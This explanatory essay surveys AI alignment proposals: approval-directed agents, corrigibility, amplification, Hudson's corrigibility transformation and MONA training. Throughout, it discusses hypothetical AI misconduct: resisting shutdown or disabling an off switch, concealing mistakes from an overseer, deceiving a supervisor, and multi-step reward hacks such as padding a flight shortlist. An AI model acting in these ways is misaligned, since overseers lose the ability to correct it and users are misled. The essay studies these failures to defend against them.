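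Christiano therefore preferred a modest version, such as what he would say "after a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions". An AI can predict this more easily, and a few hours leave less time for unexpected lines of thought. He later acknowledged that even a person's considered answer might not capture what she actually wants, for example if reflection made her selfish. He still thought some process of reflection was the best available way to find out what she wants, because any improvement on the process could become part of it.

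The diamond example sets a lower limit on how much Hugh has to think. He must use at least as much evidence and thought as the AI does, and a few hours may not be enough for that. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes imagined an AI that is developing futuristic nanotechnology and considers a plan in terms its supervisor doesn't understand. Christiano saw a similar limit on training, because if the AI learns from real judgements, people have to actually do the reflecting, perhaps in week-long sessions with existing AI systems. He called it a big open question whether that would leave them well enough informed. He proposed making the overseer more powerful gradually, since small changes are easier to predict and people can use their existing AI assistants to help make the next change.

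## Tolerance of mistakes and the case for corrigibility

Hugh will sometimes rate an action badly, even after hours of thought, and Arthur will sometimes predict Hugh's rating wrongly. Much of Christiano's case for approval-direction is that these mistakes do less damage than mistakes in a goal.

### A careless overseer

Christiano claims in *Approval directed agents* that an apathetic Hugh would produce a listless Arthur, not a hostile one. He assumes that a badly chosen goal makes an agent hostile because the agent looks for ways to achieve it, and anyone who might correct the goal is an obstacle. He also assumes that Arthur only compares the ratings of the available actions, so a bad rating leads to a bad action but gives Arthur no reason to protect the mistake.

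Suppose the traveller to Lisbon approves of any itinerary that looks tidy. An approval-directed agent might book her a nine-hour stopover, which she notices when the ticket arrives. A goal-directed agent that only aims to minimize the fare has a reason to hide the ticket from her until it is too late to cancel.

Christiano thought the design would probably also still work if Arthur reasoned wrongly about the right overseer, or if the designer misdescribed the rating process. If Arthur turned out to be smarter than Hugh expected, the only problem would be that he couldn't use all his intelligence, and people could fix that by trial and error.

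Christiano noted that people would notice the mistake quickly unless Hugh approved of actions that concealed it. Christiano had deliberate approval in mind, but if Hugh were tired and liked short, cheerful reports, that could have much the same effect.

The argument also gets weaker as Arthur considers more actions. Suppose Hugh wildly overrates one action in a million. Arthur will almost never come across one of these if he chooses among ten actions, but if he chooses among ten million, he will find about ten, and they may well be at the top of his list. A reader of Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) suggested that Arthur should allow for this by assuming that any prediction of approval may be too high, and so propose fewer alternatives. Statisticians similarly demand stronger evidence when they test more hypotheses on the same data. But if Arthur proposes fewer alternatives, he also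 finds fewer good ones. Graceful failure is therefore more plausible for an agent that compares a few ordinary actions than for one that searches widely enough to find actions that fool its overseer.

### Keeping decisions open

Christiano also argued that approval-direction locks in little, because Hugh can judge new situations as they arise. This assumes that Hugh is competent to judge them, and that nothing Arthur has already done prevents a change of course. Approval-direction guarantees neither. Even though Arthur has no fixed goal, Hugh can still approve an irreversible action, such as publishing a dangerous design.

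Hugh can also approve a change to Arthur himself. Christiano used the term "reflective stability" for a goal-directed agent's tendency to keep its goal. Arthur has no goal to protect, so he will rewrite the way he makes decisions if Hugh would rate that option highest. His stability therefore depends on Hugh. Hugh will keep him approval-directed if he is sensible, but if a clever argument misleads Hugh, he might have Arthur adopt a fixed goal, and Arthur would no longer be approval-directed.

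In Christiano's proposal, an approval-directed agent wants its overseer to become wiser and better informed. He expected the overseer's values to remain stable through these changes, but he also warned that long reflection could alter the overseer's priorities. If it does, the agent's behaviour will change with them.

Another reader of *Corrigibility* doubted that approval of each step could keep people safe. The reader argued that proving this would require showing that no series of steps, each preferred when the agent takes it, leads from the present world to one in which all humans have become paperclips. This standard is very demanding, since nobody could prove the same about a human government. But if Hugh judges only the next step, perhaps nobody ever judges where the steps lead.

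### How well the agent has to know people

Arthur will never have a perfect model of Hugh. Christiano argued in *Act based agents* that an agent can avoid the worst outcomes without one, because even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that a user would not approve of being killed. The point also holds for imitation learners, because killing her is not something the user would do herself, and for narrow value learners, because it is not a step towards anything she is trying to do.

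*Corrigibility* extends the argument to deception. Suppose Arthur is considering an action because it would mislead Hugh or stop him from correcting the system. Arthur already knows the action would have this effect, so Hugh's objection should be easy to predict.

Yudkowsky suggested that this judgement of what is easy is very anthropocentric, since people may find it obvious what counts as misleading someone only because they are people. Christiano replied that, for any kind of mind, it is much easier to tell whether a given plan misleads somebody than to invent a plan that does so strategically. An agent clever enough to deceive Hugh should therefore be clever enough to know that he would mind. Christiano added that agents get better at predicting their overseers as they get smarter, so researchers will have plenty of evidence from weaker systems first.

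This reply addresses deliberate deception well, but unintended deception less well. An agent might send the traveller short summaries because she rates them highly, and the summaries might give her a false picture of her options. The agent did not choose them to mislead her, so it may never consider whether she would object.

Christiano also restricted the claim to situations like those in the agent's training. A learned model of Hugh might fail elsewhere, and Christiano thought the most plausible remedy was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system fail and train it on them. The argument also does not show that a trained system will use its predictions of Hugh as intended, since it may have acquired other aims.

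### From short-term preferences to corrigibility

Christiano used "corrigible" in the broadest possible sense, while writers often use it for narrow behaviour such as respecting an off switch. His corrigible agent helps people find out whether they built the right AI and correct any mistakes, stay informed about what it does, make better decisions, and keep control of their resources. It also helps ensure that their AI systems continue to do all this.

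His argument that act-based agents can be corrigible has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent acts on its overseer's short-term preferences.
2. These include preferences about the agent itself, for example that it turns off when she presses the button and does not lie to her.
3. The agent can predict these preferences well enough.
4. The agent will therefore be corrigible if its overseer wants it to be.

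Christiano emphasised that this requires no special machinery. The agent turns off because the overseer prefers it to, so its designers do not have to balance its incentives to make it willing to stop.

Christiano contrasted this with an influential argument by Steve Omohundro, another writer on AI risk, that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Act-based agents are generally an exception, because the overseer has preferences about whether the agent protects itself. Omohundro had treated agents with preferences about their own utility functions as a slightly pathological case. Christiano suspected that powerful AI would typically have such preferences, as humans do.

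The conclusion follows almost by definition. Christiano stated it for a "benign" agent, one that optimizes in accordance with people's preferences. If people are unhappy with how corrigible such an agent is, it must be mistaken about what they want. Whoever builds a benign agent therefore does not have to solve corrigibility as a separate problem, but the argument can't show that anyone is able to build one.

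Another way to get an agent to accept shutdown is to give it the same long-term values as its user but leave it unsure what they are. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) explains that such an agent, in trying to maximize a person's utility, can treat a shutdown request as evidence that shutting down is best. One reader of *Corrigibility* compared the shutdown button to a sensor through which the AI learns what people think of its plans.

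Christiano objected that this kind of corrigibility is fragile. If the agent's method of inferring a person's values gives a slightly different answer from the one she would reach on reflection, the two become adversaries, and the agent may be confident that she is wrong to press the off button. An act-based agent can make the same mistake about her values and still turn off, because it only has to know that she wants it to turn off now.

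### Corrigibility and capable planning

Yudkowsky thinks that corrigibility conflicts with intelligence. He and Nate Soares argue this in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that an AI uses the same kind of thinking to find clever solutions to technical problems and to get around its programmers' constraints. Programmers could try to make an exception, so that the AI suspends part of its problem-solving when they want to correct it, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would be fragile. They therefore call corrigibility "anti-natural".

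For example, a good travel agent finds another way when a flight is full or an office is closed. An agent with this habit treats waiting for the traveller to answer a question as another delay to get around.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that researchers have struggled to define corrigibility even in toy models. In 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues looked for a utility function that makes an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent also had to pursue its normal goal otherwise, and build only successors that obey the button. They found no function that met all these conditions.

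Christiano partly agreed with Yudkowsky, whose suspicion that corrigibility has a simple core matched Christiano's sense that it is easy to learn. But Yudkowsky thought people should not rely on corrigibility unless they could write its core down formally and check it. An AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than humans, then reconsider the same principle once it is smarter and behave in ways nobody foresaw.

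Christiano replied that he hoped to train agents by having humans supervise their individual steps of reasoning. The agents would then pick up corrigibility along with other useful habits of thought, and would not hold it as a principle to reconsider. Deference would affect how an agent makes a plan, so it would not have to stop a plan already made. He gave about 50–50 odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems. He also conceded that learned corrigibility does not protect against failures of learning.

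*Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that the objection that corrigibility is anti-natural applies only to overcoming an agent's resistance to shutdown. According to the paper, a designer can make an agent cautious about drastic changes by ranking outcomes by how similar they are to the starting point and how easily people could return to it. The objection still applies to the off switch, which is Christiano's main example.

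The disagreement is partly about what kind of agent people will build. Yudkowsky's objection is strong against an agent that learns to achieve results and then has to hold back. It is weaker against one that has only ever learned to take steps its overseer would endorse, provided that such an agent can plan well enough to be useful.

### Wanting the wrong kind of control

Wei Dai's doubt about the word "control" is a problem for the premise that people want their agents to be corrigible. He pointed out that someone may misunderstand what counts as a resource, and so not want something that would be very valuable to her. She may also be persuaded by an argument from her own AI and not realise that she is no longer in control. In Christiano's argument, the agent is only as corrigible as its overseer wants, so if she is wrong about what keeps her in control, the agent will act on that mistake.

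Christiano answered that the agent should serve a person's preferences on reflection, but those are harder to predict. An agent with even a crude model of a person can predict that she wants the off button to work, but it needs a much better model to predict when she would decide, after long thought, that helpful advice had become manipulation. The argument from crude models therefore supports corrigibility in the narrow sense more strongly than in Christiano's broad sense.

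People may also sometimes want an AI they can't correct. A commenter on *Corrigibility* gave the example of AI systems that need to make binding agreements with each other. If the humans in charge can override any commitment, no AI can trust another more than it trusts that AI's user. A respondent agreed that an AI enforcing a treaty could not be corrigible by either party, and suggested that it might answer to a court instead. The respondent also considered binding agreements a separate problem from delegation, because a person who has found some way to commit herself can still delegate to a corrigible AI.

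### The basin of attraction

Christiano's second claim in *Corrigibility* is that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible over time. If this is right, an agent that starts with a crude idea of control could end up with a good one.

Agents generally prefer to build agents that share their preferences. If an agent has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it will probably pass the distortion on, and its successors may add their own. But a corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it knows the overseer would like the approximation to improve, so it has a reason to ask questions, accept corrections and build a successor that understands her better.

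Many imperfect starting points would then lead to the same place. Christiano called this region a basin of attraction, and had earlier described a "crater" of good-enough behaviour around the right one. He contrasted a balance beam, where any false step means a fall, with a ravine, where a walker who strays a little can still continue along the bottom. This tolerance of small errors was an important reason for his optimism about amplification, which makes an overseer more capable by giving it time, tools and copies of earlier AI systems. The values of these larger systems might drift, but the systems would try to correct the drift as long as they stayed corrigible.

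The claim holds better for some mistakes than for others. An agent that wrongly believes the traveller hates window seats can correct this by asking her, but one that wrongly believes she hates questions won't ask, so its mistake may last. The process can repair mistakes about her preferences only while the agent still treats her corrections as more reliable than its own opinion.

Christiano called his account a bit of a simplification, and had no doubt that some small changes to a mind would make it stop being corrigible. He thought designers would have to build agents so that the likely changes were harmless, and that act-based agents met this requirement.

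Critics have asked what would push an agent back towards corrigibility after it had drifted away. A system that could measure its own corrigibility, and train itself to increase it, would clearly have a basin of attraction around corrigibility. But nobody can measure corrigibility well, partly because it depends on the motive behind an action. One critic imagined an AI that resolves to help its supervisor unless she tries to hurt a certain other person. The AI sees no harm in this exception because it expects the case never to arise, but it has stopped being corrigible. The critic admitted that this was a made-up story about a humanlike AI, but thought the same was true of the argument for the basin.

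### Training for corrigibility alone

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mostly agrees with Christiano about what corrigibility is, but not about how to get it. He thinks Christiano expects it to emerge from training an agent to serve people's preferences, but Harms thinks developers have to train for it directly. In *0. CAST* (2024), which introduces his proposal of Corrigibility as Singular Target, he argues that aiming for corrigibility alongside other properties is probably a bad idea.

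Harms describes a corrigible agent as one that sees itself as a flawed tool and focuses on empowering its principal, the person it works for, to fix its flaws. Any other goals give the agent reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown, which may overwhelm its corrigibility. An agent whose only goal is corrigibility has no competing reason to resist correction, and it still does useful work because following its principal's requests is part of being corrigible.

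Christiano's design also has only one criterion, Hugh's rating, but Hugh can care about many things when he gives it. If he values fast work more than being consulted, Arthur will consult him less. Christiano regards this as Arthur doing what Hugh prefers. Harms's proposal would rule out this trade of consultation for speed by making Hugh's ability to correct Arthur the whole purpose of the design, so the proposal depends less on Hugh remembering to value that ability.

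Harms later found serious problems in his own work. In likely situations, his mathematical definition of empowering a person would reward an agent for ruining the world. He also concluded that the image of a basin had made his plan look easier than it was. Agents that behave almost equally corrigibly can have very different designs, so a nearly corrigible agent may need a completely new design to improve further. He still favours corrigibility as a target, but expects developers to run out of visible flaws to fix long before an agent is robustly corrigible, unless they have a much better theory of how minds work.

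There is little experimental evidence about Harms's proposal. According to the introduction to Robert Wiblin's interview with him, recorded in October 2025, Harms noted that essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks or training runs, had followed it.

### Making other goals corrigible

Some recent work tries to make goal-directed agents corrigible without relying on an overseer's preferences. Hudson starts from myopic goals, which concern the state of the world at most one step ahead. Agents with such goals are often corrigible, because an agent whose goal doesn't cover later steps has little reason to resist someone changing its goal before then. But they usually perform worse, and Hudson says that existing methods, including MONA, recover only part of the lost performance.

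By Hudson's definition, a goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if nobody could change the goal through the proper channels. He proposed a way to turn an ordinary goal into a corrigible one without losing performance. It has four steps:

1. Make the agent myopic, but reward each action immediately with its expected long-run value under the original goal. The agent now plans as well as before, but may still resist changes, because resistance raises that long-run value.
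2. Let the agent reject any change to its goal at no cost. It then has no reason to pay for another form of resistance, such as disabling the off switch.
3. Reward each action as if the agent had rejected the change, whether or not it really did. The agent becomes indifferent between rejecting and accepting.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting.

In Hudson's notation, an agent that takes action a in state s gets a final reward of Q(s, a₀) if it rejects changes and Q(s, a₀) + δ if it accepts them. Q(s, a₀) is the long-run value of the action when the agent rejects changes, and δ is the bonus for accepting them.

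Hudson illustrates this with an AI that a person will want to stop partway through a task. The table uses illustrative values: the AI gains 10 for finishing the task and loses 1 for disabling the switch, and the bonus is 0.1.

| What the AI does | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone and ignores requests to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves the switch alone and obeys requests to stop | 0 | 10.1 |
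| Disables the switch and would ignore requests | 9 | 9 |
| Disables the switch and would obey requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The AI does best by ignoring the request under the original goal, but by leaving the switch alone and obeying after the transformation.

If disabling the switch took no effort, the AI would get the same reward for disabling it as for leaving it alone, so the method works only if designers make the switch hard to disrupt. The transformation also can't fully correct a goal that includes preventing changes for its own sake, though the conference version of *Corrigibility Transformation* claims that it works for "nearly any goal". Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares, where agents learned the transformed goals and behaved as intended.

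Like Arthur, Hudson's agent chooses each action by an immediate score, but the score comes from a forecast of what will achieve the original goal. The agent can therefore use foresight that Hugh lacks. It also loses some of the protection that Hugh's judgement provides, because if the original goal is bad, the agent will pursue it competently until someone intervenes. The transformation itself does not ensure that the agent keeps people well enough informed to know when to intervene, which Hudson leaves to the goal.

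In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) gives an agent five separate scores in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding drastic effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for failing to defer. This requires a limit on how much the task can be worth. Designers must also specify the scores correctly, or the agent must learn them with only small errors. In the simplest version, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to allow it or switch the agent off.

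Nayebi also proved that no single reward, added up over time, can guarantee all of the 2015 conditions in every environment where the agent can tamper with its reward and some catastrophes earn high reward. Hugh's rating is also a single number, but the proof does not apply directly to Arthur because he does not add up ratings over time.

Nayebi showed that a corrigible policy can still leave people worse off on average. To prove that his own design benefits people, he had to assume that shutdown is harmless on average and that the person always switches the agent off when she has reason to expect its action to be worse than shutdown. An apathetic Hugh would violate the second assumption.

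## Making the overseer as capable as the agent

Arthur's decisions are limited by the weaker judge of the two, Arthur or Hugh. If Arthur can already predict Hugh's ratings perfectly, making Arthur smarter won't improve the decisions. Hugh has to become a better judge, and for Arthur to be far more capable than any person, Hugh must be too.

### Where Hugh's judgement runs out

Hugh can fall behind the agent even on ordinary tasks. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined an AI that writes his emails and sends whichever one he would rate highest. An AI that has sent a hundred billion emails may know much better than he does which wording gets a reply. He could make up for this by rating the email after his friend has answered, or by looking back on the friendship three years later. The longer he waits, the easier it is to tell whether the email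 was good, but the AI also has more room to manipulate whatever he judges it by.

Some tasks are hard to judge from the start. Christiano thought a person would find it very hard to say which of two versions of an AI-drafted infrastructure bill is better. He divided the task into searching for a bill that scores well and predicting which bills would do good. With enough computing power, an AI can easily outdo people at the search, but it is unclear how to exceed human ability at the prediction, which is the overseer's job. Christiano did not know how soon this would matter. He thought AI might transform the world before it regularly did things people can't evaluate.

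### Ways to make Hugh a better judge

The simplest remedy in *Approval directed agents* is to imagine that Hugh thinks for longer. This helps when he is short of time, but less when he lacks the ideas he needs.

Hugh can also rate the smaller decisions that lead up to an action. Christiano pointed out that if Hugh oversees each part of an agent separately, the whole agent may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. Christiano considered this an advantage, because Hugh's judgement then limits only the small decisions, and their combined result can exceed it.

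This takes an enormous number of ratings. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes notes that a person going about his day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. He estimates that an AI would need billions or trillions of ratings to do useful work. No human staff could provide that many, so nearly all would have to be predictions of what Hugh would say.

Besides computers and human assistants, Hugh can have help from earlier versions of Arthur. Arthur could help Hugh describe a better overseer, advise Hugh on his ratings, or take over as the overseer of a more powerful successor. Christiano expected this process to end up where people wanted if the early overseers approve of moving to more powerful ones and can recognise a real improvement. The second condition is hard to meet, because someone who can't follow an argument may also be unable to tell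 a wiser judge from one who is only more persuasive.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that a simulated supervisor understands. The commenter argued that the unfamiliar concept in Byrnes's nanotechnology example is either nonsense, in which case the supervisor should reject the plan, or something the AI built from other concepts that may be closer to what the supervisor knows. The proposal would help whenever the chain of explanations is short enough for a person to follow.

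### Amplification and distillation

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) combines several of these ideas in one algorithm. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, summarises it in a formula:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Here H is the human and A[n] is the agent after n rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. Hugh takes on a task with the help of many copies of the current agent. He can split the task into parts, give each copy a part and combine their answers. This is amplification.
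2. A training algorithm produces a new agent that does alone, and faster, roughly what Hugh and the copies did together. This is distillation.
3. Hugh starts the next round with copies of the new agent.

Amplification makes Hugh more capable, but each judgement then takes a lot of time and computation. Distillation reduces both enough for him to consult many copies of the agent again.

Suppose Arthur proposes to sign a 1,000-page contract, and Hugh has to rate that action. The starting agent, A[0], can check one page, and Hugh can combine reports from ten copies of it.

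| Round | Hugh consults ten copies of | Pages each copy can check | Pages the group can check | Agent trained on the group's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A[0] | 1 | 10 | A[1] |
| 2 | A[1] | 10 | 100 | A[2] |
| 3 | A[2] | 100 | 1,000 | A[3] |

After three rounds, A[3] can check the whole contract alone. Without distillation, the same check would take 1,000 copies of A[0] and 111 Hughs, with one at the top, ten below him and a hundred below them. With distillation, the real Hugh never has to combine more than ten reports at once.

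The table assumes that each new agent is as good as the group it learned from. If each one could check only 90% as many pages as its group, A[3] could check only 729 pages. Mistakes could do more harm. Suppose each one-page check has an independent 0.1% chance of a mistake that spoils the final rating. A ten-page check then has a 99% chance of having no such mistake, but a 1,000-page check has only about a 37% chance.

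Hugh could have two copies check every page. If their mistakes were independent, and a mistake mattered only when both copies made it, the chance of checking the whole contract correctly would rise to 99.9%. But copies of the same agent are likely to miss the same things. Splitting the contract into pages can also hide problems. If a clause on page 40 is harmful only in combination with one on page 900, the reports may not mention either.

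### How the new agent learns from the group

The new agent can be any of the three kinds of act-based agent, learning from the group instead of from a single person.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) treats imitative amplification, approval-based amplification and narrow reward modelling as separate proposals. In the case of the contract, an imitator learns to write reports as the group would, so it overlooks the same problems. An approval-directed agent learns from the group's ratings of its proposals, so it can raise a problem the group missed, as long as the group can recognise the problem once it is pointed out. A narrow value learner might infer that the group is looking for hidden costs and search for them in its own way.

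Approval therefore lets the new agent improve on what the group would have produced, but also lets it find answers that only look good to the group. Hugh and his assistants should be harder to fool than Hugh alone. Hugh can be sure that the group is at least as capable as the agent he consults, provided he uses its help sensibly, but the agent he is training could still be more capable than the group.

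### Whether small judgements add up to deep thought

In 2018, Yudkowsky objected that a system made of well-meaning parts need not have good aims as a whole. He imagined good people operating the parts of a computer by hand. If none of them knows what the program does, their good intentions can't influence the result. He thought the same could happen in a large group of agents who each work for a day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole task.

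His test case was a group of agents who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it. He asked how such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. He couldn't see how they would do it unless they were carrying out the steps of an intelligent program that none of them understood. In that case, they couldn't tell whether the program was using the method to help or to harm. The objection applies directly to Christiano's hope that, by approving many small steps, Hugh can get decisions too subtle for him to understand.

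Christiano agreed that putting aligned parts together does not guarantee an aligned whole. But he argued that misalignment comes from processes that optimize for something people don't want. He hoped to begin with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing one, and repeat. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how far difficult thinking can be broken into pieces, and he hoped to settle this with experiments on concrete tasks.

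They also disagreed about how the group would know it was improving. Christiano used AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a model of amplification. AlphaGo's neural network learns from the better moves the program finds by searching. Yudkowsky replied that the rules of Go determine who won, whereas Hugh's group can judge its answers only by its own opinion. Amplification would therefore work only if the people or agents in the group became very wise by thinking for longer.

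Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as necessary. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each worked only briefly. Yudkowsky was willing to believe this of a civilization of long-lived Christianos. But Christiano's training method needed many examples of people at work, which limited each person to about a day, and Yudkowsky understood that the first agents would be less intelligent than an average human. He doubted that even a very large number of them could do as well as the long-lived Christianos.

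Yudkowsky also worried that errors would build up through copying, because each round would make an imperfect copy of a group that already contained imperfect copies. He trusted an exact copy of a good person more than an AI that learns to get high ratings from that person, but he thought the danger of an imperfect copy depended on the kind of imperfection. A copy of Christiano that differed from him only in being slightly less intelligent would probably be safe, while one that people merely couldn't distinguish from him might have any flaw that people can't detect.

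His example was a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also makes the computer's memory transmit mobile-phone signals. A test that only checks whether the program solves the cube will not reveal the signals. Hugh's group has the same problem if it rates software highly because it does what they asked.

Christiano thought perfect imitation was implausible and did not plan to rely on it. He wanted a smarter overseer to examine the weaker agent's reasoning and detect harmful side effects, and separate methods for finding situations in which the agent might behave very badly. He considered both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. Approval-based distillation depends heavily on solving both, because an agent that selects for high ratings can come to favour flaws its overseer misses.

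### Staying slightly ahead

Yudkowsky also thought that a system powerful enough to predict complicated human judgements might already be dangerous, so developers would need a safe, powerful AI before they could use amplification to make one.

Christiano agreed that people can't safely oversee an arbitrarily powerful system, but expected them to have help from systems nearly as capable as the one they were training. Gradient descent makes an AI more capable gradually, so before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Hugh's group therefore has to be only slightly more capable than the next agent, and the first agent can be less intelligent than a human. Each overseer must still pass on good behaviour to its successor, so Christiano's argument that corrigible agents correct their own drift is very important.

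Another participant in the discussion gave two replies he thought Yudkowsky would make. Even the first round might need a learning algorithm powerful enough to produce dangerous agents. A long series of overseers might also be too slow or expensive to compete, in which case a less careful developer would build the more powerful AI directly.

Christiano cited AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program that became extremely strong at Go through a series of players that learned from one another. This is good evidence that a system can improve greatly through such a series, but AlphaGo Zero could always use the rules of Go to determine who had won.

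Yudkowsky had also thought it a huge demand that an AI imitate people well enough to preserve both their intelligence and their good character, especially inside a strange bureaucracy of copies. A later commenter argued that progress in language models had made this view much less plausible than it seemed in 2018. Language models do show that imitation can achieve a lot, but writing like a person is a lesser achievement than preserving that person's judgement through many rounds of copying.

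### Learning ideas that nobody in the group has

Byrnes doubts that IDA could produce a very powerful AI. He thinks IDA systems would probably matter about as much as internet search engines, as part of the background when someone invents superintelligent AI. He gives part of his reasoning in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), where he argues that an AI can't learn how to keep learning by imitating a learner.

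Byrnes's example is a program that learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch. Over a million rounds of training, it improves by changing its weights, the numbers in its neural network that determine what it does. Suppose developers train a second program to imitate the first one's whole course of learning, then freeze the second program's weights. To keep imitating the learner, the second program would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out the result of millions of steps of learning is to carry them out.

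This matters for distillation by imitation. If Hugh's group spent months developing a new field of science, an agent that imitated the group might learn its results but not how to develop the next field.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to language models with a thought experiment. Developers train a model on text that contains no linear algebra, then give it textbooks on the subject. Byrnes predicts that the model could not use them to make further progress, because the concepts are new and each depends on others. A person could spend weeks with the same books and gradually understand them, because her brain would change as she learned. Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had done this experiment.

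One commenter replied that a model can build on its earlier conclusions without changing its weights by writing notes as it works, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations suited to how it reads. Byrnes answered that notes are just more text, which the model has to understand afresh with the same weights each time it produces a word. Another commenter thought the limit came from the transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use, rather than from imitation itself. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps of computation it can do before each word.

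Byrnes's argument about frozen weights does not by itself rule out IDA, because each distillation changes the weights. He accepted that a system that repeatedly trains itself on its own output would count as a real continual learner. To rule out progress over many rounds, he also needs to claim that a closed group of language models can't invent useful new concepts and train themselves to use them. He believes this, but did not defend it at length in that discussion.

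A commenter cited a newly published AI system for mathematics as evidence that such a group could succeed. Byrnes replied that the system used Lean, software that checks whether a proof is valid, whereas people made progress in mathematics long before they had such software. This resembles Yudkowsky's point about Go. Success with a reliable checker is weaker evidence that a group could succeed when it has to judge its own work, as Hugh's group would when rating most actions.

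## Training one step at a time on the overseer's foresight

Even if Hugh's ratings are good, ordinary reinforcement learning could teach Arthur to make Hugh easier to please, because it credits each action with later rewards as well as its own. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method of the same name that credits each action only with its own reward. They cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar conceptual target, which they formalized so that they could test it.

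### Hacks that take more than one step

Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour no longer scores well. This fails if the agent's strategy is so unfamiliar that nobody notices anything wrong. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that experts understand to the area under a spotlight. Methods such as amplification are designed to widen the spotlight, whereas MONA is designed to keep the agent inside it.

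In a single-step hack, the agent takes one undesired action that gets a high reward. In a multi-step hack, it follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high return. A step ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that could affect what it does next.

Suppose the agent booking the trip to Lisbon first gives the traveller a shortlist of flights, then recommends one. Lying about the legroom in its recommendation would be a single-step hack. But the agent could also hack across both steps by padding the shortlist with terrible flights, so that the mediocre one it recommends looks like a bargain. It gains nothing from the padding unless it then makes the recommendation, which would not impress the traveller without the padding.

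Multi-step hacks can be much harder to catch than single-step ones because there are far more sequences of actions than single actions. Early steps can also undermine the overseer's evaluation of later ones, or lead to situations nobody has seen before. MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks and leaves single-step hacks to other methods.

### What each method maximizes

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, at each step i, the action aᵢ that maximizes

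r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γ^(T−i) r(s_T, a_T)]

Here sᵢ is the state of the environment at step i, and r(sᵢ, aᵢ) is the reward for taking action aᵢ in that state. E is again the expected value, and T is the last step. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps later counts as 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

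MONA trains the agent to maximize

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, such as a point for finishing the task. The approval, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much this action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The formula leaves out all later rewards, as if γ were 0, and uses the overseer's estimate instead.

The table applies both formulas to the traveller's shortlist, with illustrative ratings and no discounting. The traveller doesn't notice the trick in the padded shortlist, but finds that list a bit less useful.

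| First step | Her rating of the shortlist | Her rating of the recommendation | Credit for the first step in ordinary training | Credit for the first step in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest shortlist | 5 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Padded shortlist | 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to pad the shortlist, even though she rated the padded one lower, because the later rating outweighs the difference. MONA uses the same ratings but teaches the agent to write an honest shortlist, without her ever having to discover the hack.

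This also separates MONA from most of what developers now call process supervision. David Lindner, one of MONA's inventors, told Filan in a 2025 interview that the term once often meant the same idea as MONA. It has since come to mean rewarding each step of an AI system's work but still training on the sum of those rewards, as the ordinary method does in the table.

MONA combines older ideas. As Farquhar and colleagues note, Knox and Stone optimized human feedback myopically in 2012, and MacGlashan and colleagues found in 2017 that people's feedback often contains foresight. Neither group focused on reward hacking.

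If the approval is good enough, an agent can do well without any later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the future reward that a perfect player would go on to earn. If it equals what a particular expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as that expert and, unlike an imitator, can do better. Success in both results is measured by the reward, so they are reassuring only to the extent that the reward is good.

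### What the agent has an incentive to control

The main theoretical result, Theorem 3.1, concerns control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on something if controlling it directly could raise the agent's score. The researchers drew a diagram to find these incentives, with arrows from each action to whatever it affects. The agent has a control incentive on any item on a path from its action to a reward it maximizes.

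In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's action affects the current state, which affects the next one, and so on to the end of the task, with a reward at every step. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward from the current step onward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state its action immediately affects, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. It has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because later rewards don't count towards its score for the current action.

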